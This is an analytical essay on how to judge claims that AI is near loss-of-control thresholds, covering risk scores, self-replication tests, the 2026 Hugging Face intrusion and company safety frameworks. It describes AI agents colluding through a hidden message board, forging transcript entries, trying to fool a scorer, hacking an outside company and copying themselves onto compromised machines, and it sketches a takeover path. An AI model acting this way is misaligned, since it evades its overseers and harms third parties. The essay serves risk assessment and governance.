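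The 13 models tested scored between 0.06 and 0.17. The researchers describe this as below a substantial level, but they don't define a dangerous level, and the scores are not probabilities. Each score is the product of three fractions, so it is smaller than any of them. A model that scored 0.55 on all three factors would get 0.17, which looks much more reassuring. The score can be used to rank models, but not to measure how far any of them is from loss of control.

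Some of the score's inputs are also questionable. One test of curiosity counts how often a model asks a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. Most users would want it to ask, yet asking raises its loss-of-control score. Averaging within factors also works against the reason for multiplying them. A model that scored 0 on autonomy and 0.7 on the other two capabilities would get 0.47 for capability, even though it couldn't carry out a plan without help.

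The formula also leaves out passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing a system. The term comes from *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025). A system with no ability to evade monitoring would score zero even if people had stopped checking its decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) object more generally, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, that applying a single multiplication to all cases hides differences between mechanisms.

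### A correlation from 13 models

To test the score, Huang and colleagues built 20 scenarios with 20 variations each, or 400 cases. In one scenario, an agent has to analyse and destroy a piece of malware, and the danger is that the agent secretly keeps a copy. A case counted as a failure only if the model carried out the dangerous action and a monitor, OpenAI's older model GPT-4.1, didn't detect it.

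Models with higher scores failed more often. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84, so the score accounts for about 70 percent of the variation between models. For individual combinations of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounts for only about a third of the variation. The score is therefore better at identifying which models deserve attention than at predicting in which scenarios a particular model will fail.

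With only 13 models, the 95 percent confidence interval around the correlation of 0.84 runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. The true correlation could be 0.6, in which case the score would account for little more than a third of the variation between models. Five of the 13 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen and probably resemble each other. If those five carry only as much information as one model, the interval widens to between 0.40 and 0.97. Forty unrelated models with the same correlation would narrow it to between 0.72 and 0.91, but there aren't forty unrelated developers of leading models.

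More seriously, the score and the outcome overlap. Each scenario combines one motive, one capability and one form of evasion from the same list of 13 aspects that the score uses. Two of the 29 tasks measure how often a model completes a risky task without a monitor noticing, which is almost the definition of a failure. Some correlation would therefore appear even if both the score and the simulations had little to do with real loss of control.

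The simulations may also measure obedience. In the malware example Huang and colleagues published, the instructions tell the model to hide a copy before deleting the original. A model that does so is dangerous if someone gives it such instructions, but it hasn't shown that it would form the plan by itself.

GPT-4.1 also judged whether the dangerous action had happened. The judge had more information than the monitor and could inspect the simulated computer, but a model good enough at concealment might fool both. That model's dangerous actions would then go uncounted, and the most evasive model could look safer than it was.

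Huang and colleagues designed both the score and the scenarios, and measured both on models that already existed. They claim "prospective predictive validity" for the score, but by the standards of earthquake forecasting, it is an indicator that fits known cases and hasn't yet predicted new ones.

The study shows that results from mostly short tests, 22 of the 29 in question-and-answer form, carry information about what models do in longer tasks with real tools. It also shows that capability alone doesn't explain how often models fail. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often, and Huang and colleagues trace the difference to evasion.

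The researchers also tried to reduce the risk in one Qwen model by training it against the three motives on which it scored worst, which cut its failure rate from 32 to 25 percent. Training it against all five motives did no better and reduced its general ability more. When they also gave the monitor information about the kinds of evasion the model was best at, the failure rate fell to 22 percent. The scores can thus help developers choose what to fix, at least in these simulations.

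In a stronger test, another team would write the scenarios without seeing the list of aspects, and Huang and colleagues would publish scores for the next generation of models before that team tested those models. To justify multiplying three factors, the score would also have to predict failures better than simpler measures, such as the evasion factor alone.

### Claims that AI can copy itself

Other researchers test a single step towards loss of control. In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that AI could already replicate itself, a widely discussed threshold. They told agents built on two freely available models to replicate themselves on the local device. The Qwen agent started a working second copy in 9 of 10 trials and the Llama agent in 5 of 10.

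The models probably did what Pan and colleagues describe. But the agents started in a folder that held their own program and weights, on a machine powerful enough to run two copies. They didn't have to steal the weights, find another computer or survive an attempt to delete them. In a further demonstration, an agent copied itself before a shutdown, but only because the researchers had added code that told it to. The paper showed that AI had met its definition of self-replication. Its warning that AI systems would "form an AI species" depends on many further steps, and as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the whole pathway.

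A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), defends the approach by noting that earlier evaluators tested only separate subtasks, while this team tested the whole process. That is an advantage, but the process was easy because the set-up had removed the hard parts.

RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks by Black, Stickland and colleagues, includes the hard parts of self-replication that had been left out. The tasks cover obtaining money and computers, getting hold of model weights, copying them to a new machine, and staying there for a long time. Five leading models succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving rapidly, but Black and colleagues concluded that they didn't yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. As with other proxy tests, failing is better evidence that a model can't replicate than passing is that it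 can. UK AISI, which built the test, notes that a model that can do all the component tasks might still fail to put them together. In late 2025, the best models were good at the early stages but struggled to copy themselves to new machines and stay there.

By 2026 models could do more of the steps that self-replication requires. In Palisade Research's *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate*, agents had to break into another computer on a network and start a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33 percent. These two models can't access their own weights, so they copied those of a Qwen model instead, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* (2026) explains. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (2026), the researchers had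 deliberately made the target computers vulnerable, and outside experts worried more about criminals using such agents than about AI spreading by itself.

In October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) tested whether AI could spread across cheap household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Small models managed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 (a larger Chinese model) and stronger models managed the whole sequence.

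| Test | What the model had to do | Best result | What made it easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Start a second copy on the same machine | 9 of 10 trials | Its files and enough hardware were already there |
| Palisade Research | Break into another machine and start a copy there | 81% | Deliberately vulnerable targets |
| Zhou and Freeman | Carry out the full sequence on household devices | GLM-5.2 and stronger models succeeded | No security steps at some points, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) |

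The 2024 claim was premature as a warning that AI could already spread out of control, but models have since overcome several of the obstacles it left out. None of the three tests included a professional team trying to remove the model, so they don't show how long a copy would survive.

Estimates of how fast copies would spread depend heavily on their assumptions. Palisade Research's simulator produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes, but it assumed an unlimited supply of targets. Zhou and Freeman expect a population on household devices to take days to double. If it doubled every two days, reaching 13,000 copies would take about four weeks, which would give defenders much more time.

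Zhou and Freeman also predict that small models will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. This claim about nearness is unusually easy to check, because other researchers can rerun the tests in January 2027. The further claim that small replicators "may be possible soon after" has no date, so it would be hard to prove wrong.

### The Hugging Face break-in

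In July 2026, AI agents broke into a company that hadn't agreed to be a target. OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use one particular flaw in a program to extract a hidden code. Many of the tasks were impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

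OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal system. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without using the flaw. They could have got full marks by submitting the codes, because OpenAI's automated scorer didn't read their records. But they believed it would read them and reject answers obtained this way, so hundreds began looking for ways to fool it. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

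Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the agents as having escaped OpenAI's control. Whether this was loss of control depends on the definition, as with the coding system that deleted a company's database. A more informative way to judge how serious it was is to ask which barriers failed, as nuclear regulators do after a near miss:

| Barrier | What happened |
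|---|---|
| Separation of the agents | About 1,200 got round it |
| Limits on internet access | Agents gained wider access through another company's system |
| Hugging Face's security | Agents ran their own code on its servers and reached private data |
| Accurate records of what agents did | About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked entries, apparently small trials |
| Stopping the agents | Many stopped on 12 July, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July |

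The last row is less reassuring than it looks. Wijk and colleagues think something external probably ended the runs on 12 July, but they don't know what, so this didn't test whether the agents would resist a deliberate shutdown. Losing an earlier message board also hadn't kept agents from communicating. On 6 July, while dealing with a security flaw in the shared system, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy, erasing the messages agents had left there. It restarted its experiments the next day, and new agents were exchanging messages within about 20 hours.

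The incident provides evidence no simulation could, because the target was real, nobody had told the agents to attack it, and they recognised that the attack was out of bounds. The incident also reveals a gap in Huang and colleagues' framework, whose five motives don't directly include cheating on a scored task or helping other agents, the two that mattered most here.

It also shows why testing agents one at a time can mislead. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, over 90 percent joined in. If one agent in 10,000 would start such an attack by itself, testers who ran 3,000 agents separately would see no attack about three times out of four. With 20,000 agents able to communicate, the chance that at least one would start an attack would be 86 percent, and most of the agents that saw it might join.

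It is much less clear how close this came to severe loss of control. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, Cotra compares the incident with the simpler cheating seen six months earlier and says it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra also thinks that within another six months, leading agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden, persistent operation inside an AI company. In Cotra's account, the operation could grow as the agents draw in newer models, weaken the company's security and gradually come to control its research.

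This judgement deserves attention because Cotra had read the agents' records and was surprised by them. But "50% of the way" can't be a measurement without a scale, and the incident differs from the earlier cheating in several respects at once, including the number of agents, how well they cooperated and how ambitious they were. Extrapolating from two points also can't show that the next jump will be as large, and the remaining steps may be harder. According to a summary on URIBurner, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR had concluded earlier that agents could plausibly start small rogue operations but not make them highly robust against efforts to shut them down. The July attack doesn't show that agents can now make them that robust.

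The attack also doesn't show that agents generally want to escape human control. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Their efforts to alter records were aimed at the scorer. However, the same techniques could hide activity from people, so this finding is more about the agents' motives than their abilities.

Under their agreement with OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also didn't examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, or the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. Anyone estimating how close loss of control is would need to know most of this.

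The investigators spent only six days on site and couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes as a research prototype not intended for release. There were so many records that AI agents read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had made up about 5 percent of the attackers. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught them. The main facts seem secure because they come from a large set of messages that the investigators could trace to the agents that wrote them, but the investigators' account of those agents' motives is less certain.

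### The case for monitoring incidents

The first explanation of the July attack was wrong about the agents' motive. An early account, repeated in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026), was that the agents attacked to steal the answers to their test. A company that believed this might have protected the answers better without addressing the real motive. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies.

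*Signals in the Noise* argues for monitoring outside the companies as well, because most safety testing happens before release and many failures appear only in use. In December 2025, for example, an Amazon coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted a live system to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has found hundreds of incidents in conversations that users shared publicly. Experts interviewed for the paper considered two signs especially useful: an agent doing far more than its task requires, and an agent using highly sophisticated methods for a trivial goal.

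Public evidence is incomplete. The agents' message board was inside OpenAI, where no outsider could see it. Hugging Face could see the attack on its own servers, but not the days of preparation. The paper acknowledges that outside methods can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that agents running entirely on private computers leave fewer traces. Companies' own logs and outside monitoring therefore cover different parts of the problem.

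A count of incidents is also hard to interpret. If reports double in a year when agents do three times as much work, the rate has fallen by a third. If more users start sharing their conversations, reports will rise even if behaviour stays the same. Cotra raises the more worrying possibility that future agents will be better at hiding what they have done and companies may play down what they find, in which case reported incidents could become rarer as the danger grew.

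Companies could estimate how many incidents their monitors miss by staging some themselves. If a company secretly staged 50 rule-breaking episodes a year and its monitors caught 40, it could adjust its incident count using a detection rate of about 80 percent. That rate would be too high if real agents concealed their actions better than the staged ones did. The incident log would also need to record how much work agents did, which barriers failed in each incident, and how long people took to notice.

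Such a log would allow a better test of scores like the one Huang and colleagues propose. They could publish a score for each new model at release, and outsiders could compare it with the model's serious incidents per million hours of agent work over the following year. If the score works, high-scoring models should cause more incidents than low-scoring models doing similar work, and by a wider margin than their general ability would predict.

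## Who has to prove what, and how strongly

Even with a good incident log, people will have to decide what to do about a possible threshold before anyone knows where it lies. They need a standard of proof, which sets how strong the evidence must be before they act. They also have to agree on who bears the burden of proof, because that side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Two people can accept the same facts about a model and still disagree about releasing it because they differ on the standard or the burden.

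### When a precaution pays

Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L. If the harm has probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so the precaution pays when

p > C / L

If the loss from a catastrophe (L) is a hundred times the cost of a precaution (C), people should act once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1 percent. Of a hundred precautions taken at exactly 1 percent, about 99 would prove unnecessary, but the other one would prevent a loss equal to the cost of all hundred.

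OpenAI's new model monitoring adds about 20 percent to its computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Suppose the added cost is 2 billion dollars a year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the monitoring would prevent a loss of 200 billion dollars, it is worth the cost if the yearly chance of that loss exceeds 1 percent.

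But OpenAI wouldn't bear most of that loss. If lawsuits and lost business would cost the company only 20 billion dollars, the monitoring is worth paying for from OpenAI's point of view only if the probability is above 10 percent. Between 1 and 10 percent, it is worth paying for from society's point of view but not from the company's. This is a good reason not to let developers set the standard of proof alone, even if many of their staff care about more than the company's losses.

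### What the simple rule leaves out

Few precautions work perfectly. If one prevents only half the loss, the probability has to exceed 2 percent instead of 1.

False alarms also cost more than C, because people who have sat through several take the next warning less seriously. If F is the value of the trust that a false alarm destroys, the precaution pays when

p > (C + F) / (L + F)

With C at 1, L at 100 and F at 4, the required probability rises from 1 percent to 4.8 percent. Quiet precautions, such as extra testing, have an advantage because they use up little trust.

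C also has to include whatever people lose by waiting. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, lists new medicines among the benefits of advanced AI. If a pause delays a medicine by a year, the deaths it would have prevented in that year count toward C.

The risk of irreversible harm, however, is a reason to act on weaker evidence. A developer can release a delayed model later, but can't recall weights it has published. Suppose that permanently withholding a model would cause a loss of 100, that releasing it would cause a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous, and that the probability of danger is p. Withholding it then has a lower expected loss than releasing it only if p exceeds 10 percent. Now suppose that a three-month test would reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous, and that the delay would cause a loss of 2. Testing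 first, and withholding the model only if it is dangerous, has an expected loss of 2 + 100p, compared with 1,000p for releasing at once, so testing is better whenever p exceeds about 0.2 percent. Evidence that is far too weak to justify a permanent ban can therefore justify a short delay.

People usually disagree about the probability itself. If one expert puts it at 0.1 percent and another at 5 percent, they will disagree about a precaution worth taking only if the probability is above 1 percent. They will both accept a precaution with a threshold of 0.01 percent and reject one with a threshold of 10 percent. Averaging their estimates gives about 2.5 percent, which is enough to justify the precaution with the 1 percent threshold. But a high estimate affects an average more than a low one, so anyone could force a precaution by giving a high enough estimate.

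The rule stops being useful if someone treats L as practically infinite, as people sometimes do with human extinction. C/L is then close to zero, so any story that ends in extinction justifies any precaution, including opposite precautions. A pause might prevent a disaster, or it might let a less careful rival cause one. Choosing between these possibilities requires evidence about which is more likely, however high the stakes.

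### Waiting for demonstrated harm

Some people would restrict AI only after it has caused a given harm or researchers have validated the mechanism that would cause it. Their best argument is that warning signs have misled people before. Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats raised the death rate, and the beehive indicators also rose in hives that survived. A precaution based on an untested theory can therefore waste money or make things worse.

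Investigating a demonstrated harm also shows people what to fix. Rules based on the first account of the Hugging Face attack would not have addressed the real reason for the agents' behavior. Rules can also protect large companies from competition. Lehane acknowledges this danger in asking Congress to regulate only the few laboratories with the most capable systems.

This position doesn't require waiting for a catastrophe. Limits on how fast operators add fuel to a reactor could be justified without a meltdown, because physicists had tested the theory of chain reactions. But there is no such theory for loss of control, and people might not recover from the first severe case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that older high-risk industries improved by learning from accidents, which doesn't work if the harm is global or irreversible.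 Waiting for demonstrated harm is therefore a poor policy for pandemic risks, but a reasonable one for coding agents that delete databases, since people can restore the data and change the rules.

### Acting on early warnings

Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that turn out to be useless, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". People who favour acting early argue that waiting is the worse mistake because many precautions work only if taken before the harm occurs. For example, a company can't secure a model's weights after someone has stolen them. Lehane also considers waiting too long the greater risk, and writes of a "closing window" in which policymakers can still establish safeguards.

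A recent case supports this view. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. That level includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI isolated the model more strictly, began monitoring all its work as an agent, and paused internal activities that didn't yet meet the new security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that further tests had convinced it that Astra met the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before acting, it would have worked with a critically capable model under weaker controls for another 25 days.

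One correct warning can't show how many false ones the same policy would produce. The precautions were also fairly light and easy to reverse, so they needed little proof. The same evidence would have been a weak basis for abandoning the model. Developers have since accepted more burdensome precautions. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents.

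### Making the developer prove safety

In aviation and nuclear power, the manufacturer or operator has to satisfy a regulator that a new design is safe enough before it can operate. Critics don't have to show that it is dangerous.

The best argument for putting the burden of proof on AI developers is that they then have a reason to fill gaps in their knowledge, because those gaps delay their products. The developer owns the model, chooses the tests and profits from the release. If critics bear the burden instead, a developer can benefit from testing less, because critics then have less evidence. Lehane accepts part of this argument, writing that developers should have to demonstrate effective safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's proposed limits on pretraining loss rest on the same idea.

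Nobody knows how to supply the proof. By the rule of three, ruling out very rare behaviour through testing alone would take millions of trials without a failure. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Requiring proof to aviation's standard would therefore effectively ban the most capable models. People who want such a ban should argue for it openly.

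A better arrangement would keep the burden of proof on the developer and raise the standard as the stakes rise. A developer might need only modest evidence to run a model in an isolated test, more to let customers use it, and far more to publish its weights, because each step puts more at risk and is harder to undo than the one before.

### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Developers' current safety frameworks place some burden of proof on the developer, but critics think it is too easy to meet. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks dated from December 2023 to March 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. None stated how much risk the company would accept after safeguards, or how to estimate it. The frameworks also mostly ignored the chance that tests would miss a dangerous capability,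 and treated the company's list of dangers as complete.

Collman and colleagues' clearest example is Anthropic's framework, which promised a compelling case that no threat it left out posed a substantial risk. But the framework also left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because that capability was not yet well enough understood. Collman and colleagues point out that poor understanding of a danger is not evidence that the danger is small.

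They propose estimating the probability of each gap. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability. Its developer might think there is a 5 percent chance that it failed to anticipate this capability, a 10 percent chance that its tests miss a capability it did anticipate, and a 10 percent chance that its safeguards fail against a capability the tests found. Each figure looks tolerable, but together they leave a 23 percent chance that no working safeguard covers the capability (1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9).

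One objection is that outsiders would attack any number a company published. Collman and colleagues answer that this is largely the purpose, and that NASA publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure. Another objection is that invented probabilities give a false impression of precision. That is a fair worry, but a range such as 2 to 40 percent would at least show how little the company knows, which the word "acceptable" hides.

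Frameworks have also improved on some of these points. Collman and colleagues reviewed OpenAI's 2023 framework. Since April 2025, OpenAI has treated test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model may be hiding its ability, OpenAI says it will find a way around this or assume a cautiously high score. But the newer framework also supports the critics' point about unknown dangers, because OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if, among other conditions, it is measurable. OpenAI may study other dangers as research topics, but it doesn't set capability thresholds for them.

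The criticism is largely right about what the frameworks omit, but that doesn't show that the true risk is high. Collman and colleagues say that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, and that claim needs the same kind of support they ask of developers.

### What the rules require now

Three companies' frameworks and two sets of legal rules govern most threshold claims about leading models. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is one way developers can show they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) binds large developers directly.

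| Text | Who sets the threshold | What evidence counts | Who reviews it | What follows from uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Automated tests with preset alarm levels, deeper studies, overall judgement | An internal advisory group; company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them | The group may ask for deeper study; work on safeguards starts if a crossing looks likely |
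| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Tests and expert judgement, with few details fixed in advance | The company, with outside reviews of some risk reports | Anthropic has sometimes acted as if a model had crossed |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind | Tests against "critical capability levels" | The company's own governance bodies | Alert levels below the threshold prompt a response |
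| EU code of practice | Each developer, within the code's rules | Model evaluations and other documented evidence | The EU's AI Office, plus outside evaluators with some exceptions | The developer must allow a safety margin and judge the risk acceptable before proceeding |
| SB 53 | Each large developer | Whatever its published framework describes | The public and California's attorney general | No general rule; the developer must follow its own framework |

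In every row, the developer sets the threshold. The EU code restricts that choice most. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes it as requiring developers to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. This prevents a company from running out of thresholds as its models improve.

Letting each company choose its own threshold has the odd result that the same speedup can cross one company's threshold but not another's. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a doubling of the rate of progress. One of OpenAI's measures for its highest level is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If AI tripled the pace of progress at both companies, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold and OpenAI would still be short of that measure.

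The texts also differ on how bad a catastrophe has to be. SB 53 covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than a billion dollars' worth of property. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to meet the Californian and European rules. That document also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control.

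Evidence that a model is below a threshold often gets less scrutiny than evidence that it is above. Under OpenAI's framework, the advisory group may conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability if its scores on automated tests stay below the alarm levels, and outside testing takes place only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it. *Common Elements* found that, as of December 2025, only seven of twelve companies' frameworks described trying to bring out a model's full capabilities. Under the other five, a low score might only show that the testers didn't try hard to bring them out.

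Under the companies' frameworks, a confirmed crossing can have serious consequences. OpenAI must halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Eight of the twelve frameworks contained some condition for halting development. But a company can revise its framework, and OpenAI was already rewriting its own in August 2026. The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. This has some logic, because a safeguard prevents less harm once criminals can use another model. But if every other company is only slightly more protective than the least careful one, all of them can end up with weak safeguards.

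SB 53 gives these promises some legal force. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer that breaks its own framework faces fines of up to a million dollars per violation, though it is unclear what counts as one. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a careless claim that a model is safely below a threshold could be illegal. A million dollars is a small fine for a company that spends billions on computing, whereas the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Fining companies for broken promises also encourages them to make vague ones, since it is harder to show that a vague promise was broken.

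### How twelve frameworks scored

To measure how vague the promises are, Stelling and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

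| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The right-hand column distinguishes practices that companies could adopt now from those that no company follows. Governance has the widest gap, and a company could close much of it by copying others. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail something like an executive in charge of risk. Risk analysis is a harder problem, because even the companies' best practices combined score only 39 percent. The cost rule requires a number for how much risk a company would tolerate, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining one.

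The scores measure how far each document is from an ideal that Siméon Campos, a contributor to the study, had helped to write. They are not probabilities of safety, and a company can do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues mainly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their assessment dates from December 2025, so it doesn't cover later revisions.

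The more worrying finding is that some commitments had become weaker without a clear explanation. Many companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and outsiders can't hold a company to such wording, whatever evidence they have.

### What outside reviewers may see and publish

When developers set the thresholds and run most of the tests, it matters who checks their work. Until recently, reviewers worked under tight restrictions. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

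Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced better terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees got access similar to Anthropic staff's, along with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

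A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The terms differ. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, gets six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests. It can ask for more and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Apollo gets four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

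| Review | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June | The model and its raw reasoning, through a remote connection | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic's report | The internal report | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| METR at Anthropic, October | Similar to an employee's | No veto; Anthropic can redact confidential information |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
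| Transluce at OpenAI, November | A handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on models used only internally |

Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious weakness, since it would cover a model like the main one in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could tell the board's safety committee, which receives the full report, but it couldn't tell the public.

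Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what it learned from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Readers may be unable to check a reviewer's results even when the reviewer had good access. Despite its access at Anthropic, METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative about the speed of research. Cotra wants reviewers to publish as much evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge both the reviewers and the companies. Some details have to stay secret because they would help attackers or rivals, but each omission makes readers rely more on the reviewer's reputation.

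Money can also compromise a reviewer. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either. Both still need the companies' permission to return, which could make them reluctant to publish harsh conclusions. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure.

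### A checklist for threshold claims

The questions below apply to claims that AI has crossed a threshold, is near one or is safely below one. The right-hand column gives the answers for OpenAI's August notice about Astra. The notice was stronger on what to do than on the evidence for doing it.

| Question | The notice about Astra |
|---|---|
| What would people do if they believed the claim, and at what cost? | Isolate and monitor the model, and pause some internal work |
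| What loss would that prevent, and who would bear it? | Large cyberattacks, mostly on people outside OpenAI |
| Can people undo the precaution? Can they undo the harm? | OpenAI could lift the pause, but nobody could recall a stolen model |
| Who set the threshold, and when? | OpenAI, in April 2025, more than a year before the notice |
| Which results would have led to the opposite verdict? | The notice gave neither a pass mark nor any scores |
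| How likely are the tests to have missed something? | OpenAI gave no estimate |
| Which side wins if the evidence is inconclusive? | The side that wants precautions |
| Who outside the company has seen the evidence, and what may they publish? | OpenAI promised to involve government agencies and safety organisations, but named none |
| Who gains if people believe the claim? | OpenAI bore the cost of the precautions, but also advertised a powerful model |
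| When will someone check the claim again? | OpenAI set no date, but published a firmer verdict 25 days later |
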